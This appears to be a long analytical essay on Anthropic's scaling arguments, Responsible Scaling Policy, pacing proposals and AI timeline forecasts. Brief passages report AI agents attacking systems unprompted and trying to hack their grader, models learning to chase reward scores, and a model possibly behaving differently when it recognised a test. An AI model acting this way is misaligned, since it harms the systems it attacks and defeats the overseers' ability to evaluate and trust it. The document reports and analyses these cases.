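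Anthropic gave several reasons for working on large models. Some dangers may appear only when models are near human level. Some remedies need a capable model, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to judge and improve its own answers. Researchers also have to see how a safety method changes as models grow, and they would need large models to produce convincing evidence of danger. Anthropic added that ordinary paid access was not enough, because researchers who study a model's internal workings or retrain it have to develop the model themselves. This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to a model's parameters, but a weaker one for starting another company, since an existing developer could give outsiders that access, although OpenAI had not done so with GPT-3.

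### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The case for studying large models depends on their doing things that small ones don't. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) made that case for Anthropic. Danny Hernandez had counted training compute with Amodei in 2018, and most of Anthropic's founders were co-authors. Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws had made building a model more like engineering, because a company could estimate the loss before paying for the chips, which made large investments less risky. But any one ability, like the choice of pronoun in Gwern's example, barely affects the average loss, so it is harder to predict. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

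One of their examples was DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the multiple-choice MMLU exam, where random guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full model scored 60 per cent. Someone who had tested only the smaller versions would have had little reason to expect such a high score. However, DeepMind's next-largest version had about 7 billion parameters, so nobody could tell whether the score jumped or climbed steadily between those two sizes.

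The scoring can also exaggerate a jump. Ganguli and colleagues cited GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition from 8 to 80 per cent correct, but an answer counts only if every digit is right. If each of three digits independently had a 43 per cent chance of being right, 0.43³, or 8 per cent, of whole answers would be correct. With a 93 per cent chance per digit, 80 per cent would be. A model that got about twice as good at single digits would then look ten times better at addition. Such jumps still matter for safety because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. A cyberattack, for example, may fail completely until the attacker gets every step right.

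Developers may also miss an ability because nobody has asked the model to use it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that predictable progress attracts investment, while unpredictable abilities make the results of that investment hard to foresee.

This supports testing today's largest models. But if small models are a poor guide to how those models behave, the results may not predict how next year's models will behave either.

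### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic used its view of scaling to set a rule for when to test its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. They were modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The policy used "scaling" to mean making AI more capable through either more training compute or better algorithms, so Anthropic measured growth in effective compute, which counts both. For example, a model with twice the physical compute and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

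The policy required a new round of tests after a fourfold increase or after three months of improvements made after pretraining. It also called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the point where it would need stronger precautions. If the tests were accurate, a model could grow fourfold before the next round and still be below that point.

The buffer required Anthropic to predict particular abilities from scale. Its own researchers had said in 2022 that nobody could do this reliably. After a year Anthropic admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and that it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving more smoothly with scale. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and extended the three-month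 interval to six months, but kept the fourfold rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has no such trigger. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The policy still uses effective compute in an example explaining its threshold for automated AI research. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling and AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause.

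*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

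The bigger change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would stop delaying if it lost its lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the AI governance research group GovAI, favors honesty about these limits over promises the company would not keep, but warns that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

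### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Anthropic explained that change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some merit, but if every developer applies it to the others, none of them will slow down.

Critics had raised the problem of incentives much earlier. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complained that the company never discussed the enormous incentives for its founders, funders and employees to go faster. *Core views* acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated systems. As evidence of restraint, Anthropic said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic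 gave up a chance to be first by waiting, but it began deploying Claude once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind the frontier. Still, the need to study capable models justifies only being close to the frontier, so Anthropic needs a further argument for leading it.

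In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" by showing that safe practices are possible and letting competition spread them. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he said, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The leading company has the most influence of this kind, but he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy overall.

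His story about recruits plausibly explains how a practice spreads, but it does not show that the benefit outweighs the acceleration. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that, because it requires knowing how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The acceleration itself is easier to observe. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

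### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet.

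Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Studying them for that purpose would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. He argued that models were now capable enough to study, so an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk. *Core views* had used the same premise, that safety research needs capable models, to justify building them.

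His plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have. Democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

In the November essay he proposed a US federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. States could go further in most areas. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the waiting period.

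Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research ways to make later models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its defences against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

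The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day wait almost laughable. He had earlier compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h. He calculated that if people lose control after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would gain them 84 days.

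Even that may be generous, because Anthropic can keep doing research with its older models while it waits. On the same assumption, though, the waiting period Amodei wants in law would gain between 360 and 540 days, close to the year or more he asked for in September. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a law that does not exist. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer pauses anyway, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, but he would prefer it to stop altogether. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he believes it is possible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if democracies halted. They disagree mostly about how likely disaster is if Anthropic continues, which can't be determined from scaling laws.

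In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected more to Amodei's role than to the slower pace. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He did not want the industry to police itself. The November proposals partly meet this objection by giving powers to a government agency, although a leading company is still helping to write the rules.

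### What Gwern, Sutskever and Sutton conclude about danger

Gwern shares much of the founders' fear. In 2016 he argued that AI designed only to answer questions would lose out to AI that acts, because acting makes a system more useful and helps it learn. In 2022 he published a short story in which a company's automated training run, using methods close to existing ones, produces a system that escapes and takes over the world. He doesn't propose in either work that worried people should build such systems first.

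Sutskever did decide to build one. He wanted SSI to work without the pressure of selling products along the way, whereas Anthropic had responded to the race by trying to lead by example. By November 2025 he had moved closer to Anthropic's position. He told Patel that he now saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, because people have trouble taking it seriously until they see it. But he doubts that the current recipe is enough, so he worries mainly about a future system that learns as well as a person.

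Sutton also expects machines to surpass people, though not by scaling up language models. He told Patel in 2025 that humanity has no single authority that could prevent it, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. Anthropic treats that prospect as a reason for safety research and limits on the speed of AI development. Sutton suggested that people could choose to see such machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

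## How Anthropic's leaders get from scaling curves to a date

The waiting periods Amodei wants would gain a few months to a year and a half of time, so their value depends on how close dangerous systems are. Since 2024 he has said that what he calls powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the definition of powerful AI from Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It would use a computer as a remote worker does, for instance to order materials or direct experiments, but more skillfully than the most capable people. It could work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and its developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A system must meet all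 these conditions, so the date depends on the hardest one. This standard is much higher than Legg's "minimal AGI", which only has to do what most people can do.

### From a falling loss to a year

Amodei argued only briefly for the timing in the January essay, writing that it deserved an essay of its own. His full argument, drawn from that essay and his interviews, has five steps. He argues that loss will keep falling as compute grows, and that lower loss brings skill at almost everything. He says this skill has been climbing steadily from school level to professional level. He also argues that companies will keep paying for more compute, and that existing methods lack nothing essential.

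The evidence for the first step is good, at least for pretraining. In the February 2026 interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that reinforcement learning now behaves like pretraining. He said that on mathematics contests and a wide range of other tasks, a model's score rises by about the same amount each time developers multiply its training by the same factor. Other companies have released results of this kind for mathematics contests, but for the other tasks Amodei offered only his own account of what Anthropic sees.

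Amodei sometimes overstates the support for the second step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) cited the 2020 paper for the claim that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". That paper, which he co-wrote, predicted only loss. His January claim of predictable improvement in "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" is easier to defend. The results from GPT-3 onwards mostly fit it, apart from some sudden jumps and a few skills that were slow to improve. But the definition of powerful AI also includes skills that are very hard to measure, such as writing a great novel.

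Only the third step produces a year. Amodei told Fridman in November 2024 that models had been at the level of a high-school student, then an undergraduate, and were starting to reach PhD level, moving up about one level a year. He said anyone who eyeballed that rate would expect powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. This is an informal extrapolation from three points, and there is no particular reason to think a Nobel laureate is as far from a PhD student as a university student is from a school student. Amodei also conceded that people could quibble about which tasks the levels referred to. By February 2026 he thought models were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work and had gone beyond that in programming.

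Investment depends on revenue, and Anthropic's grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Patel asked why a company that expected a country of geniuses so soon was not buying all the compute it could get. Amodei replied that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic would have to order the data centres a year or two in advance. He said that if it ordered enough for $1 trillion in revenue and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive, but thought the trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or at most five. Anthropic therefore buys less compute than its leaders' forecast of AI's abilities would justify by itself.

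Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026. That is more than the $50 billion or so that tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have produced.

The last step is the weakest because there is no trend to extend. Sutton thinks current models lack continual learning, and Sutskever thinks they lack whatever lets people generalise from little practice. If either is right, someone has to invent a new method, and a curve fitted to existing methods can't show how long that will take. Hanson found the same gap in Moravec's forecast in 1998. Even Amodei says only that existing methods "may just be enough".

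AI might also find the missing pieces itself. Amodei wrote in January that models might be only a year or two from building their successors autonomously. In February he estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20 per cent overall, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier, and he expected the effect to keep growing.

### What Anthropic predicted, and how firmly

Anthropic made its firmest prediction in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Amodei has hedged more in his own statements, before and since.

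| Date | Prediction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, as he recalled it in 2026 | Scaling will lead to this kind of AI | About 50 per cent |
| August 2023, interview | Within two or three years, a model that an hour's conversation would hardly distinguish from a well-educated person | Possible |
| October 2024, "Machines of Loving Grace" | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | Possible, but it could take much longer |
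| November 2024, interview with Fridman | Powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 if the trend continues | A mild delay is possible, and a very long one can't be ruled out |
| March 2025, submission to the White House | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Expected, with no probability |
| January 2026, essay | Powerful AI in as little as one to two years | A "strong chance" that it is very soon, but possibly "considerably further out" |
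| February 2026, interview | A country of geniuses within ten years | 90 per cent |
| February 2026, same interview | The same within one to three years | About 50 per cent, as a hunch |
| June 2026, essay | Powerful AI after a year or two more of scaling | "Likely", if the scaling laws hold |

Amodei has made the 2024 forecast sound firmer in retelling it. He told Patel that "Machines of Loving Grace" had said powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027", though the essay gave 2026 only as the earliest date. He added that this was a hunch and that he could easily be off by a year or two. The January 2026 essay paraphrased the same forecast as one to two years away, which was accurate in October 2024 but meant 2027 or 2028 by January 2026.

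The expected date moved back eleven months between March 2025 and June 2026, a period of fifteen months. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast centred on about January 2027. Amodei's June 2026 forecast of a year or two centres on about December 2027. The comparison is rough because the company made its forecast without conditions, while Amodei made his depend on the scaling laws.

Other founders have given similar dates for somewhat different things. Jack Clark told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2025 that Anthropic expected truly transformative technology at the end of 2026. Jared Kaplan was less definite. He told The Guardian that December that he expected AI to be capable of most white-collar work in two to three years, and thought people would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Most white-collar work takes less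 ability than a Nobel laureate has, so Kaplan's remarks suggest a later date for powerful AI than the company's.

### Tasks that are hard to verify

Amodei's 90 per cent leaves a ten per cent chance of failure. He attributed about half of that to events outside the technology, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other half reflects his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, which he called his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty".

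Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can test a program thousands of times without human help. Amodei's examples of tasks that are harder to check are planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, and making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Judging the results may take years or depend on taste. A laboratory can pay people to grade the attempts, but they are slow, and a model may learn to get higher grades without doing better work.

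Patel thought this worry showed that Amodei did not believe the models really generalise, because people become good both at tasks with checkable results and at tasks without them. Amodei answered that he was almost sure because he already saw substantial generalisation from the first kind of task to the second. His worry was that this generalisation would be only partial. He had no such doubt about programming, and expected models to do the whole job within one or two years.

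Evidence from later in 2026 supports the reservation more than the confidence. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. But that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so a change would have been hard to detect.

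In November METR included tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but AI researchers routinely decide what to measure, so the first result bears directly on how soon AI could take over their research.

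A system that was brilliant only where a computer can check the answer would not meet Amodei's definition. Five per cent may be a reasonable allowance for this problem over ten years, but the allowance should be much larger in a forecast of one to three years, for which Amodei gave no separate figure.

### Other dates from similar premises

Moravec, Gwern, Sutskever and Sutton agree with Amodei that general methods improve with computing power, but their dates for human-level machines span 60 years. Sutskever declined to give a date in December 2024. A year later he told Patel it would take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

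| Author and year of forecast | Date | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About 1986 | A million dollars buys enough computing power to match a person |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | Computers have humanlike abilities |
| Moravec, 1998 | Before 2030 | Home computers match the brain's computing power |
| Moravec, 1998 | By about 2048 | Machines match the hardest human skills |
| Gwern, 2020 | 2027 | The largest training runs have enough compute to match people at predicting text |
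| Gwern, 2024 | 2028 | The date he took from Anthropic to plan his own work |
| Sutskever, 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | A system learns as well as a person |
| Sutton, 2026 | 2031, 2036 or even 2046 | General intelligence |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Moravec's 2010 date among its failures. He could not use hardware prices to predict when the programs would be ready. In 1998 he was also waiting for machines to become cheap, whereas Amodei counts on companies spending billions. Moravec's latest date was for movement and hand-eye coordination, which powerful AI does not need because Amodei's definition does not include a body.

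Sutton and Sutskever give wide ranges because they are guessing how long an invention will take. They believe a basic method is missing, and if Amodei agreed, his curve would not help him predict a date. Gwern's reasoning for his 2020 estimate was much closer to Amodei's, though he extended the loss curve instead of a series of school levels. He assumed a rate of compute growth that had already stopped holding by the time of GPT-3, so it would be a coincidence if his estimate turned out right.

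### How the forecast stands in December 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

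The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. One of his mistakes was overlooking that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

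Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025 alone.

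If Todd's rule for company leaders also holds for longer forecasts, Anthropic's March 2025 prediction, made about 21 months ahead, would come true between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2030. One of Amodei's shorter forecasts shows how much can depend on the wording. He said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and many of its customers, and that the share of code written by AI was a "very weak criterion" for productivity. He may well be right about those companies, but people had understood him to mean code in general.

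METR's time horizons are the best available measure of how long a model can work alone. A time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and Amodei cited about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in his January essay. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is 2.6 more doublings, so at that rate public models would reach it in about August 2027. That fits Amodei's "year or two longer" quite well, but it assumes a success rate of only 50%, and the smart employee he compares models to would fail less often.

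The horizon lengths are less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether tasks that take people longer are correspondingly harder for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive, but has little effect on the growth since March 2025, which happened above 30 minutes.

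Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors had put transformative AI decades away, now works at METR. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already measured about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November result suggests that her first guess was close, although the tasks have changed since.

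Evidence from work inside companies is less favourable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two leading models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

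There is also evidence that progress is speeding up. METR estimated that the rate of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research and found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. If that happens, the gaps in real work and judgement could close much faster than past trends suggest, though weak judgement is also a reason it might not happen.

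Some of what Amodei described has happened. Models prove famous unsolved theorems, the first example in his definition. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks, and they can work alone on tasks that would take a person days. Patel accepts that the August 2023 forecast about an hour's conversation came true, but he was dissatisfied because he had assumed a model that good would automate large parts of white-collar work.

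The more general abilities have not arrived. No public model reliably replaces a good employee across a range of real tasks, or outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment, though slow adoption could explain that even if the models were good enough. Amodei told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. In September 2026 he still hoped to gain a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

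The date Anthropic gave in March 2025, early 2027, has not passed, but it now looks too early for AI that meets the whole definition. It would have been about right for mathematics and close for programming. Amodei's later range of 2027 to 2028 is plausible, and depends mainly on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Even if he misses by two or three years, he will have been far closer than the researchers who expected the mathematics alone to take until mid-century. A miss would be harder to interpret than it would have been in 2024, because Anthropic has delayed training its next model and Amodei is asking governments to slow down other developers.

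## What the laboratories disclosed in 2026 about compute and algorithms

Anthropic's forecasts assume that companies will keep buying more compute, but by late 2026 its leaders were saying that compute explained less of the recent progress than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

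His co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many of these models had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish also clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. This is a large gap in the disclosure, since Fable 5.2 is the strongest model Anthropic has released.

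GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. A model that took 10^26 in 2026 would have used about 320 times as many, a growth of about 2.6 times a year. In 2018, OpenAI reported a 300,000-fold rise in training compute over about five years. Compute per training run has kept growing, but far more slowly than when Amodei formed his hypothesis.

Anthropic disclosed the figure partly because of regulation. Some American laws, including California's SB 53, use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data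 and reinforcement learning.

### Models that improved while their loss stayed the same

Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models since 2023, along with their scores on a capability index. The index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI maintains, and it merges the results of many benchmarks into a single number. These are some of the values that 机器之心 took from his charts:

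| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The Claude and GPT losses are on different scales because the two companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so losses are comparable only within each company. The three Sonnet models gained more than ten points with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so does not affect the loss.

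An index that Anthropic computes itself deserves an outside check, and one already existed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch's index. They assumed that each model m has one ability, C_m, and each benchmark b one difficulty, D_b, and fitted

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where α_b measures how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. They estimated GPT-4o's ability at 1.77 and o1's at 2.28, so on an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and steepness 4, the formula gives GPT-4o 29 per cent and o1 75 per cent. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale, because other models took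 both tests.

Their estimates put o3 at 2.51 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, the same order as in Kaplan's data. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so o3 was roughly nine months of progress ahead of GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.41 ahead of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out eight months before it. The Sonnet models therefore improved slightly faster than the best models usually did, without any improvement in loss. Some of that gain may not have come from training, since Claude 3.7 could use up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning in these tests.

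A lower loss still helped. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points, and neither model reasons at length before answering. But the data contradict the assumption, common after 2020, that a model's loss roughly indicates how capable it is. The mismatch continued in 2026, when an unreleased Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score on the index (175.8 against 177.4).

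Kaplan mainly argued against OpenAI's suggestion to slow AI development by setting a limit on loss alone. A developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how the training steps shrink at the end of a run. The same detail had led Kaplan's own team to give the wrong advice about model size in 2020. He also thought a limit on loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic had given four models the same later training and audited them for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan called this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and may have changed its behaviour when it recognised one.

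### Reinforcement learning as something to scale

A developer scales up pretraining with more text and larger models. It scales up reinforcement learning with more practice, by setting more tasks and letting the model attempt them more often. Amodei's claim to Patel that "it's actually just the same" concerns the shape of the curve: a model's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training. As a formula, this is

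S = a + b log₁₀ C

where S is the score, C the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and a and b are constants for the task. If b is ten percentage points, raising a score from 40 to 70 per cent takes 1,000 times the compute, and nine-tenths of that compute goes on the last ten points.

This resembles pretraining, where equal improvements also require multiplying the compute. But a test score can't exceed 100 per cent, so the line must eventually flatten, and developers then move to a harder test, where the trend has different constants. The 2020 scaling law for compute was based on published measurements spanning eight orders of magnitude, while outsiders have too little data to tell how far the reinforcement learning trend extends.

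Part of the improvement may also be hard to repeat, because reinforcement learning started from a small base. A laboratory that uses 1 per cent as much compute for it as for pretraining can increase that amount a hundredfold and only double its total compute. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. Once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole compute budget.

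The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both take a lot of compute to improve a model. One reason is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, every token comes with a right answer, but in reinforcement learning a model may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was correct, which is at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Developers can reward partial progress, but then someone has to design that reward, which is the human work Amodei said pretraining avoids.

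Longer reasoning has a different drawback, which is that a company pays for it every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Ord has argued that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as people do. A model that can do a new task only at such a price is more capable but not yet much use to an employer.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes how much of the progress inference scaling explains. A commenter there suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means task length grows about tenfold a year, so the cost per task would have to rise more than tenfold a year for each hour of work to become more expensive. Ord's argument looks strongest for the hardest tasks the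 newest models can do, because the price of a given ability usually falls after it first appears.

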